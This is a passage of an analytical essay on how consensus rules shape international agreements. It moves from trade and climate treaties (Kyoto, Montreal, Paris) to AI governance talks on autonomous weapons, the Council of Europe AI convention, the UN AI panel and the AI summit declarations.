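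States can also use consensus to set up strong enforcement. Under GATT, members adopted a panel's ruling in a trade dispute by consensus, so the losing country could block it. When they created the WTO, they reversed the rule so that a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments of the Uruguay Round without this change. But members still need consensus to appoint appeal judges, and by December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments that the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases. A country that loses a dispute can now often stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

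The argument is convincing about compliance statistics, which mean little unless one knows how much the treaty required. It is weaker as a criticism of consensus itself, because the main problem in the model is the lack of punishment, and a treaty adopted by vote would have the same problem.

### Whether depth drives states away

If deeper treaties attract fewer members, negotiators have to choose between a strong text and a widely accepted one. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested whether this trade-off exists in 211 global environmental treaties. They compared each treaty's features with the number of states that had ratified it by 2006, allowing for its age and subject.

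| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Quantified targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid open to all members | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |

They conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to water down a treaty to attract members, and that aid can make demanding treaties attractive.

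The figure for aid to developing countries, about seven and a half times as many ratifications, is too large to take literally. The treaties with such aid include those on climate, ozone, desertification and the law of the sea, which most governments probably had other reasons to join. The result on enforcement is also weaker than it looks because, as Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge, the enforcement clauses in these treaties may exist mostly on paper.

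The sample also leaves out every treaty that negotiators failed to adopt. If depth drives states away during the talks, as it did with production limits in the plastics negotiations, a count of ratifications will not show it. Even among adopted treaties, Spilker and Koubi found that legally "hard" ones did deter ratification, using data on 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements.

If there is a choice between depth and membership, a broad, shallow agreement can be better than a narrow, deep one. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad, shallow agreements break down sooner but leave countries better off overall. Duration alone is therefore a poor measure of an agreement's value.

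### Why states might stick to what they accepted

One argument for buy-in is that it gives decisions legitimacy. Van den Bossche says that governments comply more readily with decisions they did not oppose. This is plausible for a government that helped write the text, but less so for one that gave in under the kind of pressure Steinberg describes.

Another argument starts from the fact that no authority can force states to obey. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models organisations whose members can ignore a decision after losing the vote. Suppose C, D and E outvote the others in the five-state pollution talks and set a limit of 6. Obeying leaves A 2 units worse off than the status quo. A might still obey if it expects to win later votes and does not want the system to collapse. If it expects to keep losing, or cares little about the future,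 it will ignore the decision. Unanimity avoids this problem, and in the model it is the best rule under a wide range of conditions.

This argument supports the claim that consensus produces weak agreements as much as the claim that it produces buy-in. Party A complies with a unanimous decision because the decision requires nothing that A would have refused. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about shallow treaties.

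*On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, an earlier version of the study by Bernauer and colleagues, compares decision rules directly. Treaties with majority voting attracted more members, contrary to the initial expectation that states would avoid treaties whose governing bodies can outvote them. Unanimity made no significant difference. Excluding protocols cut the sample from 212 agreements to 145, and the advantage of majority voting was no longer significant. The effect of quantified targets was not significant in this version but was in the published one, so these estimates are sensitive to how researchers set up the analysis.

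The comparison covers how members make decisions after a treaty exists, not how negotiators adopted it. It does suggest that few states stay out of a treaty for fear of being outvoted later. The wide membership of the nuclear test ban treaty shows that a treaty adopted by vote can still attract many members. Comparing compliance would be harder, because states tend to vote on the most contested subjects, where compliance would probably be worse under any decision rule.

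### Unanimity in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign decision rules at random, which nobody can do with real treaties. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students bargain in groups of three over £20. Each student proposed a split, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked one at random to count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity, for 15 periods with new groups each time.

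In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule, compared with 70% under unanimity. The gap arose partly because unanimity required three people to agree instead of two, but individuals were also more likely to reject similar offers under unanimity. When another student offered them about 30% of the money, roughly what they could in theory expect by waiting, 64% refused under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing is riskier under majority rule because the next proposer may leave that person out.

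The rules also led to different divisions. In the last ten periods under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, nearly every proposer asked for between 31% and 40%, which left the other two with similar shares.

The delay cost little in this experiment. If later rounds had gone like the first, groups would have lost about 4% of the money under unanimity and 1.5% under majority rule. Many people would accept that loss to avoid a roughly one-in-four chance of getting nothing. But a failed climate conference can set negotiations back a year, so delay may be much more harmful outside the laboratory.

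Other experiments change one condition at a time:

- **Larger groups.** Proposals fail more often in larger groups under both rules, according to Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*. Unanimity is slower in both small and large groups, but the expected widening of the gap in large groups did not appear.
- **Hidden limits.** Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, let players conceal what they would get if the talks failed. Under unanimity, players had a reason to vote no at first so that they would seem expensive to win over, and groups reached agreement less often.
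- **Unequal fallbacks.** Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, gave some players more than others if the talks broke down. Under unanimity, a better fallback brought a player a larger share. Under majority rule it could bring a smaller one.
- **Gains that may grow.** Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2022), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, let the sum change over time. Majorities sometimes settled too early, when waiting would have given the group more to share, and unanimity was then the more efficient rule.

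The experiments on hidden limits and unequal fallbacks apply well to state A, which has good reason to exaggerate its reluctance. Because it loses least if the talks fail, it can also hold out for more. Consensus therefore protects every state from exclusion but favours those most satisfied with the status quo.

These experiments test how people reach an agreement and divide the gains. They cannot test buy-in, because the players receive their money as soon as they agree and have nothing to ratify or comply with afterwards. The experiments also require strict unanimity rather than consensus.

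### Signing is easier than ratifying

Even when a delegation supports a treaty, its parliament may not. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 global treaties from 1990 to 2005, using the size of each country's UN mission as a rough measure of how much its diplomats took part in treaty-making. Each additional diplomat made the country 0.8% to 1.9% more likely to sign a treaty at any given time. For 13 prominent treaties, they could count each country's delegates at the talks, and each extra delegate raised the likelihood of signing by 1.5% to 5.3%. They found no reliable effect on ratification with either measure.

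Elsig and Milewicz think diplomats become attached to a text they helped to write and to the compromises they made with colleagues. Consensus should strengthen this attachment, because other delegations cannot easily ignore a diplomat whose government has a veto. But the people who ratify a treaty did not negotiate it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, signatures on a convention against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131 in three months, while ratification was slow in many of the same countries.

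The study cannot show that voting would weaken these ties, since it did not compare decision rules. Governments that already like a treaty may also send more people to negotiate it. The study's finding about ratification is more useful here and is consistent with Spilker and Koubi, who found that countries are less likely to ratify a treaty that needs a supermajority in their legislature.

### Kyoto: consensus without the Senate

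The Kyoto Protocol is the best-known example of this gap. It would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level in 2008–12. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but in July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that set limits for developed countries without setting them for developing countries in the same period.

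Developing countries refused limits on their emissions. On the last night in Kyoto, the chair of the negotiations, Argentina's Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, dropped even an article on voluntary commitments for them after China, India and others opposed it. The US delegation let the text pass anyway. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

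Estrada removed the article, which made the text acceptable to every delegation but even less acceptable to the US Senate. A chair can ask a delegation whether its legislature would ratify an agreement, but can't negotiate with the legislature. Outvoting the American delegation in Kyoto wouldn't have helped either, because the United States still couldn't have ratified the agreement without the Senate's consent.

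All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets met them, nine of them with the help of emission credits from abroad. This record is weak evidence that buy-in produces compliance, because of the selection problem that Downs and colleagues describe. The United States never joined, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, left in 2012. Russia and several eastern European countries met their targets easily because their industries had collapsed before 1997.

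The parties struggled to tighten the Kyoto Protocol. They had to negotiate new targets for each period, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second. The amendment that extended the protocol to 2020 needed ratification by three quarters of the parties. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### Montreal: a modest start and repeated tightening

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The original text required developed countries, by 1999, to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries got ten extra years.

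Downs and colleagues treat the early Montreal Protocol as shallow. They cite economists who thought it mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and note that most of the reductions came before ratification. But the parties kept tightening it. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. They later added other chemicals, including a group of climate-warming CFC substitutes in 2016. All 198 parties have joined the earlier amendments, though some have not yet ratified the one from 2016.

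From the start, the Montreal Protocol has made its controls easier to tighten. The parties must review them in light of the latest science at least every four years. They can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds all parties after six months without new ratification. If consensus fails, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote, which since 1990 has also required majorities among both developing and developed countries. They have always reached consensus, but a state that wanted to hold out knew that the others could outvote it. The protocol is the treaty that defenders of consensus most like to cite, but it has a kind of fallback vote that climate negotiators have never adopted.

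Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. *Treaty amendment procedures* notes that respecting consent in this way has a drawback, since members of the same treaty can end up with different obligations.

Money and trade mattered too. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay for developing countries' extra costs. The protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive. Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes arrived quickly. Downs and colleagues themselves say that changes in technology and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement or dispute settlement.

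Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. By then the agreement required far more of its members than it had in 1987, so this record is much stronger evidence of cooperation than compliance with the original text would have been.

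### Paris: almost everyone, at a level they choose

The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country set its own target, which avoided Kyoto's fight over who had to accept one. A country must submit a target and report on its progress, but has no legal duty to reach the target. This design and the late change from "shall" to "should" let President Obama join in 2016 without Senate approval.

It also allowed later presidents to leave without asking the Senate. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement under President Trump in November 2020, rejoined under President Biden in February 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice for the second time. That left 194 parties; Iran, Libya and Yemen are also outside the agreement. Earlier that month, Trump ordered the United States to leave the underlying climate convention as well. A future president could rejoin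 the agreement in 30 days, as Biden did, but the United States would first have to rejoin the convention, and lawyers disagree about whether that would require a new Senate vote.

The US record on the Paris Agreement shows how shallow a country's support can be when it depends on one official, but the first US withdrawal did not lead other countries to leave. They had little to gain by leaving, since the agreement let them set their targets as low as they liked. Near-universal membership is therefore weak evidence that consensus creates commitment.

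The Paris Agreement relies mainly on a cycle of reviews to make up for its weak start. Countries must submit new targets every five years, and each target should go further than the last. They also assess their collective progress every five years, and in the 2023 assessment in Dubai they called for a transition away from fossil fuels. Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets, and nobody could penalise them.

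When the parties adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasts put warming this century at 3–3.5°C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under the policies then in place. Cheaper solar power, wind power and batteries explain part of the improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much the agreement contributed. The Kyoto Protocol's targets were formally stricter, but they did not cover most of the world's emissions for long.

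| Test | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition at adoption | Modest cuts in a few chemicals | Binding targets for developed countries only | Countries choose their own targets |
| Membership | Universal | Wide, but without the US, and without Canada since 2012 | Nearly universal, but without the US since January 2026 |
| Compliance | Very good, even after the rules became strict | Full among those that stayed, often with little effort | Many late targets; no duty to achieve them |
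| Later tightening | Repeated and binding | One extension, too late to matter much | Regular but voluntary |

### When a veto is worth its price

The claim that consensus produces weak agreements is most convincing when the rule gives a veto to states that the agreement does not need. The ban on landmines worked without the United States, so a US veto would have weakened the text with little benefit. The ozone agreement was different because a large producer outside it could have undone the others' cuts. If one holdout can ruin the result, the others need its consent whatever the voting rule, so they lose less by requiring consensus than it seems.

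Side payments make the veto less harmful because they let a reluctant state accept more than it otherwise would. The ozone fund did this for China and India. Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, bringing it into force, after the EU agreed to support Russia's bid to join the WTO. Such trades are harder when a government thinks its security is at stake. A side payment was unlikely to win Iran's or the United States' consent to a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme in the last hours of the NPT review conference.

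A built-in review helps if the states' interests are likely to change. Suppose the five states adopt a limit of 2, and cheaper technology later moves A's ideal from 2 to 4. A will then accept any higher limit up to 6, and so will the other four. A scheduled review gives the chair an occasion to propose one. Without a review, the states may leave the limit at 2 because nobody has put the subject back on the agenda. But if A's ideal is still 2, A will veto any increase, however often the states review the limit.

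The Montreal Protocol reduces that risk with its fallback vote, and the Paris Agreement by letting each country raise its own target without the others' permission. A chair who cannot get A to agree to a higher limit may do better to accept the low one and bargain for a provision of this kind. If A expects to lose a fallback vote, it will probably resist the provision almost as hard as a higher limit, so the best time to ask is before A knows which side of a later vote it will be on.

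## AI rules negotiated by consensus

Governments have negotiated formal rules on AI in at least three forums, and reluctant states have had different amounts of power in each. In the talks on autonomous weapons, any state could block a decision. At the Council of Europe, the most important reluctant country had no vote. At the UN General Assembly, the other states could vote if consensus failed.

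### Autonomous weapons: the expert group

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's 128 parties can add a protocol on a type of weapon, which binds only the states that join it. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war, and restricted landmines in 1996, before other governments negotiated a full ban elsewhere. They have not adopted a protocol since 2003. The parties decide by consensus and cannot vote if they fail to agree.

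From 2024 to 2026 a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote a draft from the states' proposals and revised it over two and a half years. In the final year he planned to skip the general debate and go straight to the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states that wanted to start negotiations based on his draft rose from over 40 to over 70, by the count of WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

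The group adopted its report by consensus in early September. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires human judgement and control, and says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the language that Russia, the United States and others succeeded in removing or narrowing. The final version no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a system is predictable and explainable. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some of the changes at the last minute.

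In den Bosch got every military power in the group to accept a common description of the weapons, which the US delegation said had "long eluded us", but he did not get them to accept new prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross noted that the report mostly restates general rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

### Schialer's draft mandate

The convention's parties were due to decide their next steps at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, issued a draft mandate on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that it called for a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the draft protocol within a year. The United States proposed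 a voluntary instrument and a five-year mandate.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compares the proposals with what the conference adopted:

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
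| Adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is open | 2028 | 10 a year |

The US working paper argued that governments could update a voluntary instrument more easily as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is weakened by the US timetable, which was so long that the first voluntary version would have come after Schialer's draft protocol.

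The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's position at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. It wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the laws of war to govern human decisions and that leaving each state to interpret them will produce conflicting standards.

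### How large was the majority?

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. An "instrument" can be voluntary, so the 163 votes do not necessarily show support for a treaty, though campaigners often treat them that way. Japan's government, for example, has long preferred effective rules to legally binding ones.

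A better measure is the count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign Stop Killer Robots published midway through the conference. According to Jurist, the count includes states that were only open to negotiating one. Some of the 98 may not be parties to the convention, since 6 of the 76 states on a similar list in September were not. Even so, roughly 70% of the parties were probably willing to negotiate a treaty, enough to win the two-thirds vote that many other UN bodies allow.

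Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, says that the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, like Russia and the United States, preferred a non-binding agreement. These six countries did not need to block a treaty mandate themselves as long as Russia was ready to do so.

### Russia blocks the agenda

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. The EU attends the convention's meetings as an observer and had used its speaking time in recent years to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observer organisations to a single slot at the end of each day, and to end the whole slot if any party complained that an observer had been "politicised". *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that two smaller meetings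 under the convention had ended without agendas the week before because of these conditions. Ireland called them "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States and the UK also objected.

Russia then blocked the review conference's agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported from the opening session. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the convention was working. In the Conference on Disarmament, a dispute like this can stop work for years. The review conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, kept the talks on autonomous weapons going in closed meetings, and at the end nobody objected to adopting a decision without an agenda.

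Because the meetings were closed, several countries that are not parties to the convention could not attend, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair about it, according to Bot Mutiny.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The most detailed account of the final days is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors about closed meetings. But other reports confirm the start and end of Løvold's account, and the final document matches its last step.

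| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
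| About 2 am on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 am | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. The phrase may have been meant to let each side read it in its own way, like "support" in the flood-warning example. It failed because the opponents objected to any commitment to write law, however vague.

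Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true, or Russia may have wanted its position to look fixed. The other delegations could not check at two in the morning, and they had no time left to wait for new instructions.

Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold names both the United States and Russia in his headline and says both gradually weakened the text during the week, but in his account of the last two hours, only Russia holds out. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was stalling while the US delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. By then the text no longer included the word "protocol", so the United States had already secured most of what it wanted.

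### What the mandate allows

The conference ended just before 5 am on 21 November. The expert group will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028 and must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. It will also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028.

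Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the glass could be "half full or half empty" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing, while one campaigner called it a "nothing burger" (*Killer robots*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and renewed its call for a treaty.

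The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that a 2021 review conference failed to agree on binding limits and told the group to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus" possible measures. In 2023 the parties asked for the elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for the instrument itself. This progress took five years, and none of the three mandates committed anyone to a treaty. Meanwhile, armies are using weapons with growing autonomy. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, says states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

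Schialer's draft seems to have influenced the timetable. His 2028 deadline for reporting back survived, although the United States had wanted 2031. His influence is hard to measure, because a compromise between proposals of one and five years might have produced a deadline of about two years anyway. He could not keep the word "protocol", even though a majority of the parties wanted it.

The majority could have refused the weak mandate. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject anything less than a protocol, and the more ambitious countries in the plastics talks had turned down a weak text in Geneva the year before. Accepting this one was less risky, because a two-year mandate does not fix the content of a treaty. A threat by the majority to leave would also have been weak. Russia had said in September that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive", which suggests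 it would have disliked a walkout. But South Africa, which favoured negotiations, warned against moving the talks at the same meeting, as did India and South Korea, so Russia had little reason to expect that most states would leave.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law between 2022 and March 2024. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, chaired the committee. The EU and eleven countries from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, also took part.

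Schneider controlled the drafting much more than Schialer did. With the secretariat's help, he wrote a "zero draft" in 2022, a revised version in early 2023 and a consolidated draft that summer, so delegations worked from his text from the beginning. At the request of the United States, only the EU and states that might join the convention could attend the drafting group, where governments negotiated the wording. Campaign groups could speak in the full committee but could not attend the drafting group.

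The main dispute was whether the convention should cover private companies. Schneider's early drafts covered AI systems whether a public authority or a company ran them. The United States wanted the convention to bind only governments and to let each country choose whether to extend it to companies. Canada, Japan, the UK and Israel were sympathetic. The European Commission wanted companies covered, in line with the EU's own AI law, and the EU's data protection supervisor warned against a treaty that left them out.

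As an observer, the United States had no vote and could not formally block the convention. It was still pivotal, in Underdal's terms, because the members wanted a treaty with worldwide reach and the United States, which had the largest AI companies, could decline to sign.

Article 3 contains the compromise. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. A party can apply the convention's obligations to these companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The convention also exempts national security activities and does not cover national defence.

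This let the EU say that the treaty covers companies and the United States say that it imposes no particular rules on them. Schneider brought both into the same text but could not get them to accept the same duty. As in the Paris Agreement, each country largely chooses how much it will do, though this treaty at least requires it to state its choice publicly.

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the convention in May 2024. The United States, the UK, Israel, the EU and six smaller European countries signed it on 5 September, the day it opened for signature, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. Signing is easier than ratifying, as Elsig and Milewicz found for other treaties. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and by mid-2025 nobody had ratified it. President Biden's government signed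 for the United States, but President Trump's has shown no interest in ratifying. The weaker wording on companies may therefore outlast the reason for it, like the controls on ammunition in the Arms Trade Treaty.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included creating a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left the details to later negotiations, and the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to run these as co-facilitators.

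The two ambassadors issued a first draft in March 2025 and revised it several times. The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, which gives governments a say over the list without letting each one send its own delegate. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe policy, and the panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

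The co-facilitators could settle questions such as the panel's size and how to choose its members because states' positions on them differed mostly in degree. They had much less room to negotiate what the new bodies could do. A panel that recommended policies, or a Dialogue that adopted rules, would have lost the support of governments that did not want the UN to regulate AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

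The United States objected to the panel's appointment in February 2026, so the Assembly voted on the list of members. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the US objection would have left the panel without members. The vote allowed the panel to start work, although it could not make the United States pay attention to the panel's findings.

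The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. It ended with a co-chairs' summary because the 2025 resolution called only for a summary. States had chosen to hold a two-day exchange of views, and companies, researchers and campaigners also took part. An agreed text would have required weeks of drafting beforehand, and the United States would probably have opposed anything that looked like global rules.

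Unlike a chair's text, a co-chairs' summary does not need to be adopted, so no state can block it. The co-chairs can report a disagreement instead of hiding it behind vague wording. They can also record a proposal that most speakers supported, even if a powerful state disliked it.

The co-chairs can choose what to emphasise in their summary, but the summary does not commit any government. A government can say that the co-chairs misheard it or gave too much space to others. A reader also cannot tell from a phrase like "many participants" whether the countries with the largest AI companies were among them.

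A summary can still influence later talks if delegates use it as their starting point. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, taking the earlier summary into account. Unlike the summary, those understandings need governments' agreement, so the co-chairs will face the objections that the Geneva meeting could leave unresolved.

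## Hosts and declarations at the AI summits

The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue avoided a veto by writing a summary that nobody had to adopt. At the AI summits that began in Britain in November 2023, the host circulates a declaration and each government decides whether to sign.

No treaty created the AI summits, and they have no standing rules or permanent secretariat. The host chooses the guests and the theme, and its officials write the draft declaration. The president of a climate conference has much less freedom, because all 198 parties may attend and must approve the agenda.

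### Signing instead of objecting

In the five-state pollution talks, consensus kept the limit at 4 or below, even with E in the chair. If E could host a summit where states sign individually, A could withhold its own signature but could not block the text. E could then publish a text at its own ideal of 9, and C and D would sign it too. At 8, B would also sign, and at 4, all five states would.

Silence, which counts as consent under consensus, keeps a government off the list at an AI summit.

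A reluctant state still has some leverage if the host badly wants its signature. News reports about an AI declaration without the United States or China will mostly be about who is missing, so a host may try to win one signature by weakening the text for everyone. Such a state is pivotal in Underdal's sense, even though it has no veto.

Hosts settle the wording first and collect names afterwards. *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris text that the Council of the European Union circulated three days before the summit, begins with a placeholder, "Participants from XX countries". *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), which contains the Council's copy of the New Delhi text, also uses placeholders, giving the endorsing countries as "A", "B" and "C". Governments can also sign late, as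 New Zealand did when it joined the first declaration almost a year after the summit.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its aim was "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Britain published the summit's declaration on the first day, so officials must have agreed on the wording beforehand. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it.

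*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. The signatories resolved to study these risks together, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They also agreed to develop policies based on risk, which could differ with "national circumstances", but the declaration did not require anyone to pass a law or test a model.

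Britain's choice of theme probably made the warning easier to agree on, because governments that had accepted an invitation to an "AI Safety Summit" could hardly object that the text focused on safety.

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit together in May 2024 and split it between leaders and ministers. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither document. The leaders also agreed on an annex on safety science, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). The network of AI safety institutes grew out of this annex. It refers to a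 chair's statement on safety testing from a leaders' session at Bletchley, so the Koreans were continuing work Britain had begun.

The ministers' statement was the most specific of the summit texts on frontier risks. It described models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. The ministers planned to work with companies on thresholds beyond which a risk would be too severe without safeguards. They also planned to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish their own plans for handling severe risks.

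The leaders' list was short mainly because the hosts had invited few leaders, so it does not show that a stronger text deterred countries from signing. The ministers' list is more informative, because China sent a delegation to that meeting but did not sign.

### Paris

France called its February 2025 summit the "AI Action Summit" and gave it five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India was co-chair.

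EU governments discussed drafts of the declaration on 14, 21 and 31 January and received the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that all of them had approved it by the evening of 6 February. The summit opened four days later. Any later substantive change would have meant asking all 27 governments to approve the text again.

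This timetable disadvantaged the United States. President Trump took office on 20 January, when a draft was already circulating, so his administration had about two weeks to influence it. More time might not have helped. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. France could hardly have removed these from a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI without starting again.

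By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the declaration. The United States and Britain refused. If adoption had required consensus, either refusal would have prevented France from getting the declaration adopted.

Britain gave different reasons from the Americans. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

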